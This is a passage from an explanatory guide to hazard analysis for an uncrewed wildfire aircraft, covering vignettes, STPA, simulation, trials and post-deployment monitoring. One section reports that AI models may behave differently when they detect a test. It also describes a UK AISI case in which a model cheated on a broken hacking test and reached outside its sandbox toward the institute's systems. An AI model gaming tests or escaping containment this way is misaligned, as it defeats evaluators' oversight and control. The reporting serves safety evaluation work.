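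Such a search needs something to simulate. The fire service has no flight software yet, so at most it could search a simple model of distances and speeds like the one above.

The reviews also show how little anyone knows about completeness. Zhang and colleagues separate three meanings of coverage: how much of the scenario space a search has explored, what share of the dangerous scenarios it has found, and what share of the system's weaknesses it has exposed. Safety depends most on the share of weaknesses exposed, but researchers can directly measure only how much of the space they have explored. Among the studies that used coverage measures, the reviewers found none that validated their results against the real world.

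More recent work has not filled this gap. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that search methods concentrate on producing violations and that it is still difficult to make the scenarios varied and sufficient. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing for cars driven by a single learned model, found 16 studies on generating critical scenarios and one on whether the testing was complete.

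### Vignettes from incident reports

Records from related systems can supply combinations that neither an array nor a list of categories would suggest. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write hazard scenarios in the style of the confidential reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff voluntarily submit to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

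The analyst chooses an outcome, such as a crew taking evasive action, and can specify some of the circumstances. The model produces a list of factors, including the weather, the light, the phase of flight and human factors, and a short narrative that connects them. This is close to a vignette, but it already includes the bad outcome. A vignette writer should remove that outcome so that the analysts can look for others.

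Each scenario gives reviewers links to the most similar real reports, from a set of 1,993 that the researchers had put aside. It also has a plausibility score, which depends on whether its causes have occurred before with the same outcome, separately and together. Suppose poor visibility and a shift handover lead to evasive action in a scenario. If past reports of evasive action mention each cause but never both together, the scenario scores one out of two, with one point for the separate causes and none for the pair.

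The score reflects whether precedents exist, not how frequent they are, so one report counts as much as a thousand. A middling score may be more useful than a high one for choosing vignettes, because it can mean that every part of the scenario has happened but nobody has reported the combination.

Mascia and colleagues generated 200 scenarios with each of 12 configurations of three small language models. The share of invalid scenarios, such as those with the wrong outcome, was 13 percent in the configuration they selected and 98 percent in the worst. They also built a hybrid in which the model writes only the narrative. An evolutionary search chooses the factors by repeatedly varying and selecting combinations of them. The hybrid eliminated invalid scenarios and made the quality of the narratives more consistent.

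Mascia and colleagues judged a scenario realistic if it resembled at least one of the reports they had set aside. By that standard, the factors their chosen model produced were clearly better than random ones and about as good as those from specialised search methods. But a possible event that resembled none of those reports would score badly. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest asking experts to rate the scenarios. The reports are also biased towards events that people survived, so they contain too few catastrophes.

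To keep the prompts short, the researchers left out the fields that describe a second aircraft, reasoning that incidents with several aircraft are rare. The wildfire team would lose the information it needs most if it did the same, because the fire service's question is about keeping aircraft apart.

The team could reduce the bias by using the reports to extend its list of conditions instead of copying whole incidents from them. It might read twenty reports about crewed aircraft at fires, note every circumstance that is missing from its log, and add the important ones to the array. The new vignettes would combine real circumstances in ways not found in any report.

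Once the planning software exists, the team can also record where its decisions differ from a person's. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which automated driving software runs in the background while a person drives, and engineers look for moments when the software would have acted differently. This can reveal situations that are dangerous for the software but uneventful for a person, which accident records do not contain. The fire service could do the same by running the planning software on the ground during a crewed mapping flight.

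### Four ways to select

Teams usually choose vignettes because they are typical or severe, cover the conditions evenly, or resemble something that has happened.

| Rule | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Representative: choose the most common conditions | Hazards in routine work, such as LS-1 and LS-2 | Rare combinations, such as LS-6 |
| Worst case: choose the most demanding conditions | Hazards that need several difficulties at once, such as LS-6 | Hazards that occur when the equipment works, such as LS-1 |
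| Coverage-driven: spread the levels with an array | Pairs that nobody would have chosen, such as the lost link and the tanker in LS-3 | Most combinations of three, and any condition not on the list |
| Incident-based: start from reports | Circumstances that nobody would have invented | Hazards that are new to the system, such as the mix-up between versions of a plan in LS-2 |

Without operational data, the representative and worst-case rules are hard to apply. Nobody knows which conditions will be common for a system that has never flown, and to pick the worst case the team has to know what is dangerous before it has done the analysis. The team can choose vignettes for coverage without knowing either, so coverage is the best starting point. It can then add severe cases and incidents to the array. For the wildfire system, this means the ten vignettes in the repaired set, plus one for the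 combination in LS-6.

### When to stop

The car industry also has no agreed method for deciding when a set of scenarios covers enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with nine specialists in testing automated vehicles, each from a different company. None reported an established method. They rely on requirements, coverage measures and experience, and a shortage of time or money sometimes limits how much they test.

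Safety engineers often aim to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". As Zhang and colleagues observe, a team that uses this principle to decide when to stop needs some estimate of the remaining risk. The wildfire team has no such estimate, but it can set a rule based on its own findings and write it in the log before the analysis starts. It stops when all three of these are true:

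- Every possible pair of levels appears in at least one vignette that the team has analysed.
- Every larger combination that a reviewer, a list of categories or an incident report has given the team reason to fear has its own vignette.
- Ten more vignettes, drawn at random from the remaining combinations and analysed by somebody new to the project, have produced no new requirement.

The last condition gives outsiders a number they can check. Without night flights by tankers, 72 of the 81 combinations are possible, and the team has analysed 11 of them, leaving 61. If ten of those, chosen at random, add no requirements, the team can be 95 percent confident that no more than 14 of the 61 would have added one. This assurance is modest, and it assumes that the new analyst would recognise a hazard on seeing it. Like an estimate from two teams' lists, it also doesn't cover anything the vignettes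 exclude. If any of the ten produces a new requirement, the team draws ten more.

The rule requires at least 21 vignettes, but with only four conditions, a team that has the time can use 30 and include every possible combination of three. The rule becomes more useful as the number of conditions grows, since ten conditions at three levels allow 59,049 combinations. If somebody later adds a condition to the log, such as wind, the team has to extend the array and repeat the random check.

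## What vignettes show compared with simulation, trials and field data

The wildfire team's vignettes only describe the aircraft, so analysing more of them won't show the fire service whether the aircraft it buys will behave as described or how often something will go wrong. That requires simulation, in which a computer plays out missions; trials, in which people fly the real system to test it; or field data from ordinary use.

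An analyst who finds a hazard in a vignette has shown only that nothing in the description prevents it. In LS-2, for example, the aircraft apply an approval to the wrong flight plan because the approval does not identify the plan's version. The supplier's engineers may always have intended to number the versions and never thought to say so. In that case the aircraft would not have this hazard, even though the finding is correct for the concept as described.

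| Source | That a hazard is possible | That the system as built produces it | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | Yes, if the description is accurate | No | No |
| Simulation | Yes, within the model | Only if it runs the real software in an accurate model | Only for the mix of conditions the modeller chose |
| Trials | Yes, if it comes up during a trial | Yes, in the conditions flown | Roughly, and only for frequent failures |
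| Field data | Yes, but only after it has happened | Yes | Yes, after enough missions, while the use stays the same |

Analysis on paper can be useful even when a real aircraft is ready to fly. In a case described in the Department of Defense's testing guidebook, experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun test flights. The experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. For instance, the procedures for passing control between the software and a person were sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that transfer safe might not have been safe. Nobody knows how many of the 50 issues would have caused problems in flight, because the team changed the procedures before flying.

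### How many clean missions it takes

Trials and field data can give a failure rate, but slowly. Suppose every mission has the same chance *p* of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* missions is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If all *n* missions go well, the team can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would have made this less than 5 percent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

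After 300 missions without a failure, the fire service can say that the failure rate is probably no worse than 1 in 100. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 such missions. If the service flies 100 missions in a fire season (an invented figure), it would need three years to support the first claim and 300 years to support the second. A single failure in *n* missions raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so 300 missions with one failure support a claim of only 1 in 63.

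Even these figures are optimistic, because three hundred missions over the same hills with the same two operators are not really independent. If the supplier also updates the planning software after mission 200, a somewhat different system flew the first 200 missions, and someone has to decide whether they still count as evidence.

Analysing a vignette does not increase *n*, but it can lead the team to a hazard that did not arise in 300 clean missions. In LS-6, old positions misdirect a helicopter pilot. This requires a lost link, a shift handover and a helicopter, in that order. If that sequence occurs in one mission in 1,000, there is a 74 percent chance that it will not occur in 300 missions, in which case those missions would not reveal the hazard.

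Once the team has a description of the sequence, it can stage it. Suppose a trial crew flies LS-6 30 times, with a radio operator playing the helicopter pilot and no helicopter in the air, and the new operator always gives a safe answer. By the rule of three, the chance of a wrong answer in that situation is probably no more than 1 in 10. If the situation arises in only 1 mission in 1,000, LS-6 should cause trouble in no more than 1 mission in 10,000. It would take 30,000 ordinary flights without trouble from this hazard to support the same limit, and the staged flights support it for this hazard only. The result depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which has to come from field data, and on the operators not having guessed what the trial was about.

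### Simulated flights of a trained drone

Simulation is cheaper than flying, and it can run once the real software exists, even if the aircraft isn't ready. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to adapt STPA to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The adapted method keeps STPA's losses and hazards, but it looks for loss scenarios by experiment because software trained this way has no written decision rules for an analyst to read.

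The simulated mission reads like a short vignette. A small drone takes off with a package, crosses open ground, flies through a forest and delivers the package within half a metre of a target. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the drone on the whole mission, then divided the mission into phases and tested each one separately. Their published results cover the phase in which the drone has to get round a tree.

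The drone succeeded in all 20 runs with no wind and in every run at a wind speed of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95 percent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9, which the study calls medium wind, and 40 percent at 18. The rate was 90 percent in still air with a cluster of three trees.

The study lists four unsafe control actions for this phase: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, it swerves when there isn't one, it reacts too late, or it does not steer hard enough. An analyst could have listed all four without running a simulation. The simulation showed that this drone's main problem was not steering hard enough, though in medium wind it also steered too hard. It also showed a wind speed at which the steering problems became serious.

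Even with one tree and no wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the minimum separation, which the study defines as a hazard. It still reached its target in every run, so a supplier who reported only the success rate would have reported 100 percent and left the hazard out. The analysts had reason to measure the separation because they had written down the hazard before the first run.

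Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of a constant size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. The drone failed once in 20 runs at 4.5 metres per second, and with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as about one in five. Even if all 20 runs had succeeded, the rate could still be about one in seven. Setting a wind limit is sensible, but supporting this one would take far more runs, which are easier to do in simulation than with a real drone.

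The researchers also added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They have not published the results, so it is not yet known whether the findings made the drone safer.

### Whether simulation reveals only what it was set up to test

In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a proposal from NASA's Ames Research Center, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues call for more simulation in early hazard analysis. They accept much of the objection that simulation can reveal only what somebody set it up to test. They warn that many simulations are laborious to build and check, and that the results still depend on what the analyst assumed.

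The drone study illustrates the objection. Its method allows for faulty sensors, slow motors, fog and moving obstacles, but the published tests varied only the wind and the trees, so they could not have shown what the drone does when a bird flies at it. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare cases and that real flights may reveal problems no simulation can capture.

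The Department of Defense recommends automatic domain randomisation, in which software generates large numbers of test situations by varying conditions such as the weather, terrain and sensor noise. This will produce combinations that nobody would have thought of, but people still choose what varies and by how much. A simulation of the wildfire system could therefore run a million times without a tanker pilot saying "leaving" if nobody chose to vary what pilots say.

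The objection is stronger for a simulation's inputs than for its outputs. The researchers chose the wind, but the trained software steered the drone too hard in it without being programmed to. In a vignette, the analyst has to supply both the situation and its consequences, and can easily assume that the software will behave reasonably. A simulation that runs the real software generates the consequences, so the analyst doesn't have to assume them. For that reason, the guidebook advises testers to use the actual software in simulation where they can, although suppliers may not want to hand it over.

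The guidebook also tells testers to use simulation as a complement to live tests and to check its predictions against them. It describes tools that search a simulation for conditions where a small change makes a large difference to the outcome, which are good conditions for real flights. In the drone study, success fell most steeply somewhere between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, so a team with a limited budget for real flights should spend much of it on tests in that range.

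### Observations from real operators

The mistakes people make with a system are hard to simulate. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment observed some of them during a five-day course for operators of a drone swarm called Valkyrie. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used these observations as input to a form of STPA that focuses on coordination.

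The course had a day and a half of teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees controlled up to three drones and took turns as the mission operator, who assigned tasks to the drones, and the vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and the discussions after each session. Strong gusts interrupted one of the two examination sessions they describe, and the other went ahead in poor visibility under low cloud.

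They report three main problems. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, particularly when swapping roles. The system's spoken alerts, such as "new detection", were useful but sometimes came so fast that people missed things. Trainees were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task.

A control structure would have an arrow from one operator to the other, and an analyst would probably have considered a missing or late order. It is harder to imagine an order that arrives on time and in clear words, but that the other operator hears as a suggestion. The wildfire team's shift handover has the same weakness. When the outgoing operator says "I'd leave that stretch for now", the next operator may not realise that the stretch is closed.

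The observations also showed that a drone's automatic fallback worked reliably when the drone lost its radio link or ran low on battery. Analysts working only from a vignette may or may not find reasons to worry about a lost link, but they can't show that the fallback works. The study doesn't give the number of lost links, though, so readers can't apply the rule of three.

Stensrud and colleagues say that their design changes and training directly improved how well operators understood the drones and one another. The evidence is thin, because the paper gives no measurements from before and after the changes and no list of what the same analysts would have found without the observations. They are more cautious about the simulator, which has the same operators' screen as in flight but lacks the time pressure of a real mission and the stress of working with other people when something is at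 stake. Trainees who coordinate well in the simulator may not do so on a real mission.

### What analysts missed about the early Space Shuttle

For most systems, nobody works out how wrong the early analysis was, but the Space Shuttle is an exception. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's risk model from the end of the programme, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. It estimated that the first flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew.

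Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare this figure with estimates from the time. In 1982, a year after the first flight, a consulting firm relied on engineering judgement and put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another firm made more use of failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. The first estimate was too low by a factor of at least 80, and the second by a factor of about three.

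They also tried to estimate how much a careful analysis would have missed, by removing from the model what NASA had learned from the fatal Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the 25th of the programme, the actual risk was about five times the reduced model's estimate.

These hindsight figures all come from a model, which may be wrong. NASA completed the first 24 flights without losing a crew, and the chance of that would have been only about 12 percent if the risk had been a constant 1 in 12 per flight. The crews may have been lucky, or the estimate may be a little high. Even so, those 24 flights could not have justified the optimism of 1982, because by the rule of three they supported only a claim that the risk was no higher than about 1 in 8.

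The early analysts had considered the causes of the accidents. Before Challenger, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold. Before Columbia, they knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the belief that these dangers were small to overconfidence after earlier successes and to models that nobody had checked properly. People who use vignettes could make the same mistake. Even if the wildfire team lists LS-1, people may start to treat it as a theoretical problem after the fire service flies 24 missions without a collision.

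Nuclear power is the opposite case. The first full study of reactor risk, in the 1970s, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 years and had three such accidents, or one per 5,000 years. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only one of the three, Fukushima, to a kind of danger the study had covered. Inadequate control-room instruments made the Three Mile Island accident worse, and Chernobyl began with operators taking wrong actions that risk analyses of the period did not include. A vignette about an operator with a misleading instrument panel might have helped there. It would have helped less with Challenger, where the engineers already knew about the hazard and needed a better estimate of its size.

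New systems also tend to fail more often early on. Benjamin and colleagues counted launches of rockets from several countries and found that 28 percent of early launches failed, compared with about 7 percent over the rockets' whole history. They recommend that anyone setting a limit on acceptable risk leave a margin between that limit and the calculated risk, to allow for undiscovered or underestimated dangers.

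The risk does not necessarily fall by itself after that. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly improved over its first 25 flights and that it fell in steps, mainly after an accident had exposed a cause. The risk also rose by an estimated 80 percent or so when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a government directive, and more debris hit the orbiter. A fire service that changes the aircraft's batteries or its radio procedures should expect to revisit its analysis, however good its record.

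### Invented situations put to real AI models

Analysts can test some AI systems directly on an invented situation. They describe the situation to the model or simulate it, then record how the model responds. This measures the real system's behaviour, although the situation is still notional.

Suppose the wildfire supplier adds a language model that follows the radio traffic and tells the operator when a stretch is clear. The team could give it a transcript in which the tanker pilot reports that the tanker "is leaving", run this 200 times, and count how often the model reports the stretch as clear. If it does so 30 times, the team has a rate of 15 percent for the central mistake in LS-1, before any aircraft has flown. But that rate applies only when a pilot says those words, and the team still doesn't know how often pilots say them. The 200 runs also test only one situation, and a slightly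 different wording could give quite a different result.

A larger difficulty is that the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in a real situation, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. The usual way of writing vignettes makes this more likely because almost every detail matters, whereas real radio traffic is full of weather reports and half-finished sentences. If the team tests a model with its vignettes, it should embed them in that kind of material and include many episodes in which nothing goes wrong.

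The other difficulty is that an invented situation can have real effects. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of a model's hacking skills that was impossible to solve because somebody had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach the institute's own test systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage. The mistake had created a situation that nobody had planned to test, and the test was less contained than its designers had thought.

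If the fire service tests a model that can send messages, it should connect the model to a copy of the dispatch system. Otherwise, somebody may clear real airspace for an invented tanker. A notional vignette on paper doesn't carry this risk.

### Turning assumptions into tests, limits and monitoring

Once the wildfire system exists, the most useful thing the team can hand over is probably its assumption log, which lists what the analysis took for granted. An assumption that a trial can settle becomes a test point, and one that the fire service can make true by decision becomes a limit on use. Somebody has to monitor any assumption that depends on other people or the weather, or that may change over the years.

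| Assumption in the invented log | What it becomes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft obey an order to clear a stretch as soon as they receive it | Test point | The supplier sends the order at every stage of a flight and times the response |
| Ten minutes is long enough to clear a stretch | Test point, then a limit on use | A trial crew flies the longest stretch into a measured headwind, and the service sets a wind limit |
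| The operator has no other task | Limit on use | The service gives the operator no second duty until a trial has included one |
| The operator and the tanker pilot can talk by radio | Limit on use | Nobody launches the aircraft until the two have made a radio check |
| A tanker stays over the stretch that the service has announced | Something to monitor | After each fire, somebody compares the tanker's track with the closed stretch |

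The ten-minute warning shows how an assumption can change from one kind to another. On the longest stretch, a headwind of 10 metres per second uses up all ten minutes. If the service stops flying near tankers when the headwind exceeds 8 metres per second, the aircraft needs only a little over seven minutes. This gives the service a margin but adds the assumption that somebody at the fire is measuring the wind where the aircraft are.

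The Department of Defense's guidebook describes several ways to apply such limits, including certifying a system task by task, much as a person gains qualifications. The fire service could first approve the aircraft for fires with no crewed aircraft nearby, then for fires where tankers are flying, after trials of the closure procedure. This would prevent LS-1 during the first season, when the service knows least.

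Another is runtime assurance, in which a simpler and more predictable program monitors the autonomous software and takes over if it approaches a limit. For the wildfire system, such a program could compare each aircraft's position with the closed stretches and turn it back at the boundary. This would work even if nobody understood why the planning software had sent the aircraft there. According to the guidebook, the safe boundary is hard to define, and a program that always turned back an aircraft short of energy could prevent one hazard by causing another.

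Some assumptions will remain untested even after all the trials. According to the guidebook, autonomous systems will need testing after they enter service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular exercises in realistic conditions and teams that deliberately try to make the system fail. This work costs money for as long as the system flies, which may be one reason published analyses of concepts seldom have any follow-up.

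Mbaye and colleagues propose building the follow-up into the hazard analysis. Analysts would first use software to extract relevant material from incident reports and other records of similar systems. They would then describe the new system's functions in a formal modelling language, so that a computer could simulate what happens when something goes wrong. Once the system entered service, they would add its own records to the same model and rerun the simulations. The process is meant to support expert analysts, who would still decide which of the extracted material to believe.

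Wildfire work is one proposed use. An uncrewed aircraft may watch a fire on one flight and deliver supplies on another, with quite different functions and dangers. A hazard analysis for the first job does not cover the second, but a model that analysts can quickly change and rerun would make it easier to extend the analysis. So far this is a plan, with no results from a real system.

The fire service could do a modest version of this with a spreadsheet. Suppose the team finds from the first season's log of radio calls and tanker tracks that tankers are typically still over the stretch for 40 seconds after the pilot reports leaving. That answers one of the team's open questions. The team can then revisit every vignette that includes the call, and the service can tell operators to wait two minutes before reopening a stretch. If something happens that fits no vignette, the team writes a new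 one.

Monitoring the assumptions also partly solves the problem of rare accidents. A collision with a tanker may be so unlikely that the fire service never sees one, and 300 missions without a collision are weak evidence about the risk. But LS-1 includes an earlier step, in which an operator reopens a stretch while the tanker is still there. If that happens in one mission in 50, it will almost certainly happen within 300 missions, and probably about six times. The service can count these events, find out why they happen and see whether a new rule makes them rarer. Without LS-1, the service might have both the tanker tracks and the radio log but no reason to compare them.
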